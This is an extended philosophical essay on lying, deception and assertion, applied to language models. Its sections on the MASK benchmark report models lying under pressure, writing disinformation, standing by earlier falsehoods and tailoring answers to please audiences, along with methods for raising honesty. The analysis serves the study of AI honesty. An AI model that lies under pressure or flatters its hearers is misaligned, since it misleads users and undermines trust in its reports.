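Artiga and Paternotte's own definition faced a similar objection. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has eaten one learns to avoid both. Seeing a monarch makes it more likely, from the bird's point of view, that a viceroy is there. If this counts as misinformation, the monarch is deceiving the bird, even though all the bird needs to know is that the butterfly tastes bad. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte reply that a deceptive trait must have the function of producing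 a state in the receiver that represents the world falsely. A monarch's wings at most hide its species from the bird, which is different from deceiving it.

The definitions may also count too few cases as deception. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, point out that an animal that sees a mimic learns something true, that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic. Similarly, the male firefly's probability of 0.8 is correct for a male who has seen a flash, because four flashes in five come from a mate. So it isn't obvious that a *Photuris* female misleads him. Fallis and Lewis propose a new account of signal content on which the receiver is misled. Artiga and Paternotte can say that the flash puts the male in a state that represents a *Photinus* female as present, and that this is false whatever the odds were.

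If they are right, the victim of deception must be able to represent the world falsely, but the deceiver need not represent anything. A speaker can therefore deceive people in this sense even if it has no beliefs, let alone a moral sense.

### Truthfulness as a habit and as a virtue

If truthfulness is only a tendency to say what one believes, an amoral speaker can be truthful. The clerk at the real ferry has this tendency, though only because honesty brings his passengers back. The engineered reporter is more truthful than the clerk, at least if it has beliefs. The young children Reid describes, who tell the truth by instinct, are also truthful in this sense.

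Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, distinguished truth in the intellect, which a person has when she grasps how things are, from truthfulness, a virtue of the will that disposes her to express what she has grasped. He thought animals express things by instinct, without intending to, whereas asserting something means producing a sign with the intention of expressing it. An animal's cry therefore can't be truthful or untruthful in his sense, even if other animals can rely on it.

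In Aquinas's view, an assertion can be opposed to truth because what the speaker says is false, because she means to say something false, or because she means to produce a false belief. He thinks that lying consists in meaning to say something false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta has told the truth by accident, but Aquinas would say that he lied.

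The clerk seems able to meet these conditions, since he intends to express what he believes. But Aquinas also connects truthfulness with justice. He argues that people couldn't live together unless they believed one another, so they owe each other the truth. On this fuller account, a truthful person tells the truth because she owes it. The clerk also tells the truth but lacks this virtue, much as a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears inspectors isn't just.

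An amoral speaker who refuses to lie even when lying would benefit her is harder to classify. She might value speaking truly for its own sake. She has the virtue of truthfulness if it consists only in a firm will to say what one believes, but she may lack it if it also requires seeing the truth as something she owes to her hearer.

The difference affects what people praise more than what they can rely on. A passenger can catch her ferry by trusting the clerk, and if he had strong reasons to lie, she would do better to trust the engineered reporter. But when a witness tells the truth although she will lose her job for it, people admire her. They might value the reporter just as much, but only as a reliable instrument.

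### Bullshit

In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986), Harry Frankfurt describes a speaker, the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth so that he can lead people away from it. The bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and some of it may happen to be true. One of Frankfurt's examples is an Independence Day orator who talks grandly about the nation's founders. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to teach them any history, true or false. According to Frankfurt, a bullshitter hides his lack of interest in getting things right.

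The swindler lies about her timetable, because she knows there is no ferry. But when the pensioner asks what he might see on the island, she says there are always seals on the north shore in June. She has never been there and says this only to make the trip sound attractive. She knows he expects her to have some basis for the remark, and she conceals that she has none. She fits Frankfurt's description without needing a moral sense.

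Her remark about the seals isn't a lie on the traditional definition, because she doesn't believe it is false. Some philosophers think a speaker lies if she asserts something she doesn't believe. There is a similar dispute about deception. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is dangerous. Carson thinks Michael has deceived her, although he didn't believe he was telling her anything false.

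A speaker that doesn't know that truth matters is different from one that knows and doesn't care. Suppose an alien recites sentences at home for their rhythm, as people hum tunes. On Earth, it says "The bridge is closed" to a walker because it likes how the sentence sounds. It isn't yet a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because it doesn't know that anyone expects it to care about the truth and so isn't hiding its indifference. It becomes a bullshitter if it learns that people act on such sentences and keeps reciting them to walkers while appearing sincere.

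The imitator fits even less well. Truth makes no difference to what it produces, but it makes no difference to how dice fall either. Unlike the orator, the imitator has no purpose for its words and conceals nothing. The looser definition of lying also gives an odd result. The imitator believes nothing, so it never believes what it says, and if it could assert, it would be lying even when it said that bridges cross rivers. The definition makes sense only for speakers that can have beliefs.

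People can still call the imitator's output bullshit if they mean only that nothing in the process checked it for truth. The lack of checking is a good reason not to rely on the output, but it isn't a criticism of the imitator's attitude, because the imitator has none. If an editor prints the imitator's sentences as news without checking them, Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter fits the editor.

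### Misleading, lying and being to blame

Suppose a woman tells a walker the bridge is closed, and he goes five miles out of his way before he learns it was open. He may think that she misled him, that she lied, and that she is to blame. He needs different evidence for each judgement.

A listener can show that a speaker misled him by comparing what she led him to believe with the facts, without knowing anything about her mind. To show that she deceived him in Artiga and Paternotte's sense, he also needs evidence that her remark had the function of misinforming. For a person, this is usually evidence of what she was trying to do, while for a firefly, biologists can ask whether the flash spread because it attracted prey.

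To show that she lied, he needs evidence that she was making an assertion, or at least a statement, and that she believed the bridge was open. The fact that it was open is only weak evidence that she believed it was, because she might have seen a barrier and drawn the wrong conclusion. Stronger evidence would be that she crossed the bridge herself ten minutes later or told her sister to take it. On the traditional definition, he must also show that she intended him to believe her. None of this evidence depends on her having a conscience, though a liar who feels no guilt may be less likely to give herself away by blushing. Researchers who test language models for dishonesty also have to find out what the speaker takes to be true.

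Blaming her requires evidence about her control over what she said, her reasons for saying it, and what she understood. Reid takes it as a first principle of morals that nobody deserves blame for something wholly involuntary. Even a lie may not deserve blame, as with the virtuous liar who protects a friend from a murderer. Someone can also deserve blame without lying, like Mary, who deceived John with a true statement, or a driver who carelessly repeats a rumour that sends an ambulance the wrong way.

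It is also unclear how much an amoral speaker must understand to be blameworthy. The swindler knows how her victims will feel, but if she can't appreciate why that matters, people disagree about whether she is to blame, as they do about psychopaths. The pensioner can call her a liar without settling whether someone who can't care about right and wrong deserves blame. He can walk to the harbour to find out that she misled him, and talk to the printer who made her tickets to find out that she lied.

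## Whether language models assert, and how their honesty is tested

Researchers who want to know whether a language model lies have to infer what the model treats as true from its answers or its internal activity, because they have no witness like the swindler's printer. They also need a view on whether models assert anything before they can call a false answer a lie.

### How training shapes a model's answers

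A language model may pick up falsehoods that people often write during the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Still larger models then did better.

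In the second stage, developers reward some answers over others. They may reward answers that are correct, that agree with a reliable source, or that human raters prefer. These aims can conflict, since a rater who wrongly thinks the bridge is closed may prefer the answer "Yes, it's closed". Ren and colleagues cite tests in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences. This complicates Butlin and Viebahn's view that the second stage can give a model's outputs the function of being true, because if training rewards outputs for winning approval, their function may be to please.

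### The airport loudspeaker

Suppose an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight leaves from gate 12. The next day, a computer makes the same announcement in an artificial voice. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, see no good reason to call the first announcement an assertion and deny that the second is one. Both have the same function, sound much the same to passengers, and give them knowledge for the same reason.

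Freiman and Miller argue against the condition, which they trace to Bernard Williams, that a speaker can assert only if it can be insincere. Philip Nickel accepts a version of this condition but thinks some machines meet it, because a designer can deliberately program a machine to say something false. For example, a recording may tell a caller that she is third in the queue because the designers thought this number would stop her from hanging up. The airport computer has no such program, so the condition excludes it, and Freiman and Miller conclude that the condition is too strict.

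They call the computer's announcement a quasi-assertion. On their definition, a machine's linguistic output is a quasi-assertion in a given context if and only if

1. its designers built it to produce the output in a way that people experience as sufficiently like testimony, and
2. the output conforms to an epistemic norm that is similar to the norm for human testimony in that context, or depends on it.

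The date stamped on a photograph can meet this definition, because people read it as if someone had told them when the photograph was taken, but an ultrasound image can't, because it isn't linguistic.

Read literally, the second clause implies that an output that breaks the norm isn't a quasi-assertion, so a computer that announced the wrong gate wouldn't have made one. But Freiman and Miller also say that their definition makes outputs subject to the norm, which is a better reading because it allows for false announcements. They also say that machines which make quasi-assertions do assert, though differently from people, whereas "quasi" usually implies something short of assertion.

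Chatbots easily meet the definition, because developers design them to answer in ordinary sentences and users expect the answers to be right. But a date on a photograph also meets it, so the definition does not distinguish the date from a chatbot that can explain its answer.

Freiman and Miller list four differences between human and machine testimony, which they say reflect the technology of their time. The first two are that machines weren't playful and could speak only in the contexts their programmers had planned for. Both claims are now outdated. Williams and Bayne, writing about chatbots a few years later, describe them as playing, pretending, quoting and giving warnings. The third difference is that machines make mistakes no person would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol.

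The last difference is that human testifiers have moral worth and machines don't. Moral worth concerns how others should treat a speaker, not whether the speaker can tell right from wrong. The swindler has moral worth, since it would be wrong to torture her, but she isn't moved by the moral worth of others. So moral worth doesn't distinguish speakers with a moral sense from those without one, even if it distinguishes people from machines.

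### Pretending that chatbots speak

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbots' sentences are literally meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that chatbots don't assert. He draws on three kinds of argument from the philosophy of language.

- Words refer to things through a chain of earlier uses. On one version of this view, a speaker joins the chain only by intending to repeat a word, and chatbots have no such intentions.
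- Words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something, and chatbots don't intend to communicate.
- Speech has meaning because speakers follow conventions. Nobody follows a convention unless they could do otherwise, and a chatbot can't do anything except what its program makes it do.

If these arguments work, they would exclude even a chatbot with a moral sense if it lacked the relevant intentions or choices, but they give no reason to exclude the swindler.

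Yet people learn things from chatbots. Someone who asks the digital assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned a fact. Mallory explains this by comparing chatbots to props in a game of make-believe. A doll, for example, prompts children to imagine that it is a baby. Words can be props even if nobody wrote them. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, which a passer-by could enjoy as a story.

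People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. In the same way, Siri's user learns the name of the capital by imagining that someone is telling her.

Mallory uses this idea to defend Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. In the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what people typed and asking simple questions about it. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with the program, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA could cause delusions in normal people. On Mallory's account, the secretary could have known that it was a program and imagined that it was a therapist, just as someone can cry at a play without believing that anyone has died.

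The make-believe explanation suits ELIZA better than it suits recent models. Williams and Bayne object that it makes a chatbot a more effective prop than a calculator, but no more of a speaker. ELIZA's questions didn't depend on any facts about the world, whereas a trained model's answer about Burkina Faso depends on something it has retained about Burkina Faso. Mallory can accept this, since he also compares chatbots to scientific instruments. But then make-believe explains only why the answer seems like speech. The user can learn from the answer because the model is reliable, as with a thermometer.

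### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots make proto-assertions, an intermediate category between full assertion and no assertion at all. They reach this view by arguing that chatbots partly meet several conditions for assertion that they are said to fail.

One condition for asserting something is understanding it. A model trained only on text has never seen anything red, but neither has a person born blind, and she can partly understand the word. Understanding other concepts, such as addition, genes and moral wrongness, seems to depend less on the senses than on knowing how to reason with those concepts.

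A second condition is belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a sentence was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So the patterns affected what the models produced, as beliefs affect what people say.

The evidence about intentions is weaker. Researchers have found internal states that start a model on a task, such as translating a text into Spanish or naming a country's capital, and Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may partly function as intentions. But Grice requires a speaker to intend that a hearer believe something, which is different from intending to name a capital. Williams and Bayne concede that models reasoned unreliably about people's minds in the tests available in 2024, but reply that proto-assertion may need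 only some sensitivity to what the audience knows.

Finally, an asserter may have to grasp the norms of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) provides some evidence that models do. It examines how models interpret a speaker called Robin, who might say, "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe it is." This could be true, but it is a very odd thing to assert. The study compares the models' interpretations with four rules that Robin might follow. Under the simplest, she may say anything true. The second allows for times when she isn't asserting, such as when she reads aloud, teases or misspeaks. The other two also allow for these times, but one adds that she may assert only what her evidence justifies, and the other that she may assert only what she believes.

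The rule about belief fitted the models' answers best. In one situation, the rule about evidence allowed Robin to say the odd sentence and the rule about belief didn't. All but one of the models from the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku families ruled the sentence out. So these models seem to distinguish asserting from reading aloud, and to expect an asserter to believe what she says. But they were interpreting someone else's remarks, and the swindler also knows what people expect of an honest speaker.

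Mitchell Green and Jan Michel say that the speech acts of promising, asserting and betting are all-or-nothing. They may be right about the acts, but Williams and Bayne are concerned with the ability to perform them, which children seem to acquire gradually. A child learning a card game may know that she can lose the counters she pushes forward before she understands why anyone would risk them. It could then be unclear whether she is betting, even if betting is all-or-nothing.

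In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) also puts language models in an intermediate position, as genuine participants in linguistic practice that lack the reflexive agency of responsible speakers.

Marsili takes a different approach, even though his own definition of assertion has precise conditions. In a talk called *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, he traces the dispute about machines to a dispute about what asserting requires. He extends each of the main proposals to machines, without defending any one of them, and argues that machines' utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why many people feel that language models assert in one sense and don't in another. For example, a chatbot that gives reasons for its claims and withdraws them when it is wrong does fairly well if asserting means answering challenges, but it may do no better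 than a thermometer if asserting requires having something to lose.

On this view, "Do language models assert?" has no answer until someone says which conception of assertion they mean. The argument that amoral agents can't assert must also specify a conception, because its first premise states a requirement for assertion. A pluralist can accept that one kind of assertion requires respect for the hearer and that another doesn't. The argument could then show, at most, that amoral speakers can't make assertions of the first kind.

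### Are language models amoral?

So far, the obstacles to machine assertion have mostly been a lack of beliefs, intentions or interests. Whether current models lack a moral sense is a separate question. People who disagree about it may have different abilities in mind, such as answering moral questions well, being guided by moral considerations when acting, or being a moral agent.

Good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of a moral sense. Levy objected that prisoners could pass a test of moral judgement by predicting other people's answers. This objection is stronger for models, because the first stage of their training rewards prediction. In the second stage, raters may reward answers that sound decent. A model can therefore explain why robbing a pensioner is worse than robbing a bank even if nothing about pensioners ever affects what it does.

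Researchers have to look at how a model behaves to show that moral considerations guide it. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Ten of the outcomes were honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten were dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. A model's preference for honesty was the average value it gave the honest acts minus the average value it gave the dishonest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often on a separate test. The correlation was about −0.52 when the researchers counted every example, and stronger when they left out examples on which a model had no consistent belief.

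The choices predicted behaviour on a different task, which suggests that they weren't empty talk. But a company that trains its model to favour honest acts probably also trains it not to say false things, so the preference may not cause the behaviour. A preference for honesty also isn't always a moral one. The clerk at the real ferry would choose to return the wallet too, because his passengers might hear about it. Better evidence would come from changing only a morally important detail. If a model became less willing to call a dangerous bridge safe after being told that someone was about to drive across, and no rater or instruction had taught it to react this way, it would seem to be responding to the danger.

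*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler considers four abilities that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She argues that none of them requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent.

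She argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind action can all exist without any particular feeling. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard, yet feel no longing for it. An intention may consist in having a plan. If some beliefs, desires and intentions work this way, an agent could act on them without ever being conscious.

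Semler thinks an agent has a moral concept if it can use the concept accurately and in sophisticated ways. This probably includes telling moral rules from conventional ones. It may also require the ability to recombine ideas freely, so that an agent that can think dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think cats are cute and dogs are scary. People who think moral judgements consist partly of feelings will not think this is enough. For Prinz, a robot without feelings would be in the same position as Mary, who learned all her ethics from books.

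If Semler is right, a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't by itself make it amoral. But she doesn't think current machines are moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence an agent needs, since they don't respond to moral reasons or understand morality. She also argues that they can't act intentionally, because they have no mental states.

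If her last claim is right and models have no mental states, they aren't moral agents. They also have no beliefs, so they can't lie on any definition that requires liars to disbelieve what they say. They would be amoral, but that wouldn't be why they couldn't lie. Marks and Tegmark's experiment counts somewhat against her claim, at least if a state that tracks truth and affects what a model produces is enough like a belief. The debate about mental states is still open. If she is wrong, models might turn out to resemble the swindler, with beliefs and goals but little or no moral motivation.

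### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A model with more knowledge will usually produce fewer false statements, but this doesn't make it more honest. Ren and colleagues argue that developers often mistake tests of knowledge for tests of honesty. Their test, MASK, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when nothing in the prompt encourages lying. They published 1,000 of the test's 1,500 examples and kept the other 500 private so that they could tell if developers had trained models on the published ones.

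Each example concerns a proposition that the researchers know to be true or false. One is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true because the rate was 11.4%. The test then has four steps.

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. For instance, the prompt might ask it to write a press statement for a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty.
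2. In separate conversations without this pressure, they ask the model about the poverty rate three times. For yes-or-no propositions like this one, they also ask two indirect questions to check that its answers fit together.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and records what each implies about the proposition. "All the evidence indicates" counts as a clear answer, but "some people say" doesn't.
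4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief shown by the neutral answers. If they differ, the model has lied. If the model avoided the issue under pressure, or had no consistent belief, the example doesn't count as a lie.

The program also compares the model's belief with the facts and scores accuracy separately. A model that says the poverty rate was 3%, with or without pressure, is inaccurate but honest. A model can also lie by saying something true. If it believes that poverty was below 5% but says under pressure that it was above, MASK counts the statement as a lie. Aquinas would likewise say that Sartre's prisoner lied when he accidentally gave away his comrade's hiding place.

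*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure that MASK uses. Some prompts give the model a motive to deny a widely known fact. Others give it a fact privately and encourage it to tell the user something different. The rest ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

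#### What the test found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, including the leading ones of early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they highlight, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current systems.

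The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model didn't lie, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, but none of the models for which the researchers give a breakdown was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. In at least 27% of cases, then, Claude must have evaded the question, refused, or had no consistent belief. Whether it is a flaw to count evasion as honest depends on whether an honest speaker must only avoid lying or must also say what they believe.

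Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. However, larger models also had consistent beliefs more often. Since a model can't count as lying without a consistent belief, the smaller models had fewer chances to lie, which may explain part of the lower honesty scores of larger models. The researchers think that differences in honesty come largely from choices developers make in training.

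Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make models more honest, and both helped somewhat. Putting an instruction to be honest before each prompt raised the honesty of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. They also compared the internal activity of models told to be honest with that of models told to be dishonest, then trained the two Llama models so that their activity moved in the honest direction. This raised honesty by 6.6% and 13.1%. Neither method eliminated lying, and neither would show that a model had acquired a conscience. A model that says fewer false things because it was told to be honest may only be following instructions, as it was when it wrote the false press statement.

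#### Doubts about the test

The researchers treat a model's answers to neutral questions as its belief. But these answers may be only what usually follows such questions in written text. The imitator, which has no view about the bridge, could give the same answer five times. The consistency checks make this less likely but don't rule it out. Evidence from inside a model could help if the model's internal activity still tracked the truth while the model denied it under pressure.

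Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, using questions meant to take it out of the role it had been playing. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases in which it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This supports the claim that the test detects contradictions GPT-4o could recognise. It doesn't show that GPT-4o recognised them at the time, since it may have done so only when questioned.

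Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intention that someone believe the false statement. They don't test for this intention in MASK, but say it is built into the examples, because the prompts describe realistic situations in which people could use the text to mislead others. This shows that someone wants to mislead, but it may be the user, not the model. Suppose a human copywriter drafts a false press statement for a client. The copywriter has done something wrong, but many people would say that the client makes the assertion by publishing it. A model that writes disinformation on request seems to be in the copywriter's position, while one that gives a false answer directly to the person asking is closer to a liar.

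Finally, MASK tests only for false statements. A model that deceived someone by saying something true, as Mary deceived John about Valentino, would pass.

### When a mismatch is a lie

Suppose a bridge is open, and a language model consistently says so under neutral questioning. When a ferry company's prompt gives the model a reason to say otherwise, it tells a driver that the bridge is closed, and he takes the ferry. The model's conflicting answers and the fact that the bridge is open show that the output misled him. If the company wrote its prompt to mislead drivers, the output may also be functional deception. Both conclusions hold whether or not the model made an assertion.

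Whether the model lied depends on one's theory. For Grice, it lied only if it intended the driver to believe it and to recognise that intention. Researchers could test for this by having the driver tell the model that he doesn't believe it. If the model then looked for more convincing evidence, as the engineered persuader would, it would be behaving as though it aimed to make him believe it.

On Bernard Williams's earlier view, MASK helps to show that a model can assert. His machine printed something other than its conclusion only when it broke down, but a model isn't broken if it says one thing when nothing is at stake and the opposite when it has a reason to. A sceptic can reply that the ferry company, not the model, decided what the model would say, just as car makers decide that speedometers will show a speed higher than the real one. But the company has less control over the model than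 a car maker has over a speedometer. The same pressure makes some models lie and others evade the question, so the outcome depends partly on the model.

If asserting means making a commitment, the most relevant prompts are those that ask a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, because they show how it responds to a challenge. A model that repeats its claim about the bridge and invents a barrier to support it is doing what the swindler did with her timetable. But this is still only behaviour. Someone who thinks commitment requires understanding will want to know whether the model treats the challenge as something it has to answer or is only continuing the conversation in the usual way.

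On other theories, no result on MASK would be enough to show that the model lied. Butlin and Viebahn would say that the model hasn't asserted anything unless losing the driver's trust would be bad for it, though the company may have made a proxy assertion through it. Almotahari would say that the model lacks the respect for the driver that assertion requires. On Mallory's view, the model lies only in the game of make-believe, and a researcher who finds the mismatch has learned something about a prop in that game. On Williams and Bayne's view, it would be natural to call the false statement something like a proto-lie, which resembles a lie to the extent that the model resembles an asserter.

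Almotahari's condition does not affect whether a model has lied under the traditional definition of lying, which requires a statement rather than an assertion. If a model believed the bridge was open but told the driver it was closed so that he would believe it was closed, the model would have lied to him even if it had no respect for him.

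## Who answers for what a machine says

Suppose a company's chatbot tells a driver that an open bridge is closed, so he pays for a ferry. He wants his money back and wants to know who has to answer for the false statement, but he may not care whether the chatbot lied. On one view, the company made the statement through its chatbot, as a minister makes one through a press officer. The company would then have asserted that the bridge was closed, even if chatbots can't assert anything.

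### Speaking through someone else

Philosophers call it proxy assertion when one party, the proxy, speaks for another, the principal, and the principal is the one who asserts something. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* begins with an example from 2017, when Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones and Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, read out a denial. It was Obama who denied the accusation, though Lewis did the speaking. In the same way, a man abroad can sell his house by giving someone a power of attorney to sign the papers.

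According to Ludwig, proxy assertion depends on an arrangement that the people involved accept. The principal has to authorise the proxy to speak for him, and his hearers have to understand how such arrangements work and know that he has authorised this particular person. Ludwig contrasts a gun, which fires whatever people think of it, with a banknote, which can pay for things only because people accept it as money. A spokesman's words can count as Obama's because people accept the arrangement in a similar way.

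Ludwig thinks that a spokesperson fills that role by acting intentionally, so a machine without intentions can't be one. But people might still accept its outputs as the company's words, just as they accept a stamp on a contract as official even though the stamp has no intentions.

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) applies the idea of a proxy to programs that generate text, such as route directions. He divides authorship between the program and whoever uses it. The program supplies the content, since its directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, for example, may include sentences that no human has ever considered. But Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold a computer to account for what is asserted, so the force of an assertion has to come from a person or company, if it comes from anyone. He compares the program to Lisa, an eight-year-old whose father, Bart, sends her out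 for a bag of whole wheat flour. She chooses the brand and does the talking, but Bart has to answer if anyone asks why he bought it.

In another of Nickel's examples, a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. On the proxy account, we would naturally say that the people behind the scheme lied to the drivers.

If this account is right, a machine without a moral sense can take part in an assertion, because its principal supplies whatever the machine lacks. A human proxy doesn't obviously need a moral sense either. The ferry swindler, for example, would make a capable press officer.

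### The station, the company and the assistant

The proxy account works best for recorded announcements. If a station recording says there is a gap between the train and the platform, the rail operator has told passengers so, because its staff chose the words. The account works nearly as well for an airport computer that announces gates. Somebody decided that the computer should announce whichever gate the schedule gives, even though nobody chose the words "gate 12". The airport's managers know what kinds of sentence the computer can produce and what would make each one true, so they can endorse its announcements in advance.

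A company may answer for what its chatbot says even if nobody at the company foresaw the chatbot's sentences, since a minister can't foresee everything her press officer will say either. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues. A ferry company seems to do something similar when it puts a chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions. If the chatbot gives a departure time, the company has told passengers when the ferry leaves. But the company has authorised the chatbot to speak about only some subjects, so if a passenger asks whether he should leave his wife and the chatbot advises him to, few people would think that the company had taken a view of his marriage.

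Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose assistant whether the footbridge in her village is safe, and it says yes. Nobody at the company that developed the assistant has heard of the footbridge, and the company may warn users that answers can be wrong, which is nearly the opposite of endorsing them. The woman isn't the principal either, since she asked because she didn't know. She would become responsible for the claim if she copied it into a letter to the council and signed it, but until then it's hard to find anyone who has asserted it. Williams and Bayne think most conversations with chatbots are like this, and that the proxy account therefore leaves out the cases that made people wonder about machine assertion.

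Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the account fails even for some products sold by well-known companies. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if Alexa tells him the sun is shining and it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. Amazon's engineers didn't control what Alexa would say, and Alexa isn't defective, because Amazon sold it as a device that has to learn. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots themselves or admit that we have no language for what they do. He prefers the first option.

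Löhr's weather example isn't very convincing. A company that sells a device partly as a source of weather reports invites people to rely on those reports, even if it can't control each one. The footbridge is a better example, because nobody offered to speak about it. Even there, we have more than Löhr's two options, since we can say that the assistant misled the woman as a faulty instrument might, or that it made a quasi-assertion or a proto-assertion.

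Butlin and Viebahn raise a different difficulty, which Williams and Bayne develop. A man who reads out another person's script is only a conduit. A press officer who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her principal believes, and people can sanction her if she gets this wrong. If a chatbot is a conduit, the proxy account classes it with talking clocks and leaves out its ability to explain and defend its answers. If it is like the press officer, it must be capable of assertion itself, and the account was supposed to avoid the question of whether it is. Lisa is not a middle case, since an eight-year-old can make assertions of her own.

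This difficulty concerns what the machine has done. The ferry company may still have asserted something, and that is all the driver needs to show to get his fare back.

### How people judge machine speakers

Ordinary people seem willing to say that machines lie. In an experiment with 399 participants, Kneer (2021, *Can a Robot Lie?*) tested whether people would attribute an intention to deceive to a robot, call its deceptive statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blame it as much as a human. The answer to all three questions was "a resounding yes". If these answers reflect what people mean by "lie", lying in the everyday sense doesn't require a human speaker. They don't show whether participants thought the robot had a conscience, or whether they were right to think it could intend anything.

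Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, studied blame in more detail, though for pollution rather than speech. Each of 513 people in the United States read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

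Jarvis's knowledge affected how much people blamed him far more than the type of agent he was. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, his knowledge explained about 22% of the differences in blame, and the type of agent about 4%. The type of agent had no significant overall effect on how wrong people thought the action was. People blamed the firm about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in three of the four situations.

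People also blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm, although the difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when someone has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. According to the proxy account, this is roughly what people should do. They also point out that a robot that learns from blame might learn to prefer actions that harm people, since these would bring it less blame than actions that only risked harm.

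To test whether participants attributed knowledge to the robot only as a figure of speech, Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate four descriptions on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" in inverted commas, that he had information, and that he was aware. Participants were no more inclined to prefer the cautious wording for the robot than for the employee. But participants had read in the story that the robot knew and could make decisions. They may also judge a robot in a story differently from a chatbot they have used.

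Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes another study, in which 498 people each read about a robot that lied about the world, hid an ability it had, or seemed to have an ability it lacked. Participants found it most deceptive, and approved least, when a robot hid an ability, for example by secretly filming a household. They also tended to blame the robot's developers or owners.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology a chatbot might give for a wrong answer: a stock phrase, an explanation of the error, and an expression of empathy. People generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred empathy when the chatbot had given a biased answer. The study measured which apologies people preferred, not whether they thought the chatbot was sorry. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz doubt that chatbots can apologise at all, because apologising involves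 expressing remorse and taking responsibility. A company, which can refund the customer, could still apologise through its chatbot, as it could through a letter.

### Developers' rules on honesty

Companies that develop language models publish rules about what the models should say. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard than most people set for themselves. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with. The rule covers white lies and misleading statements that are technically true, so it would rule out Mary's remark about Valentino's illness.

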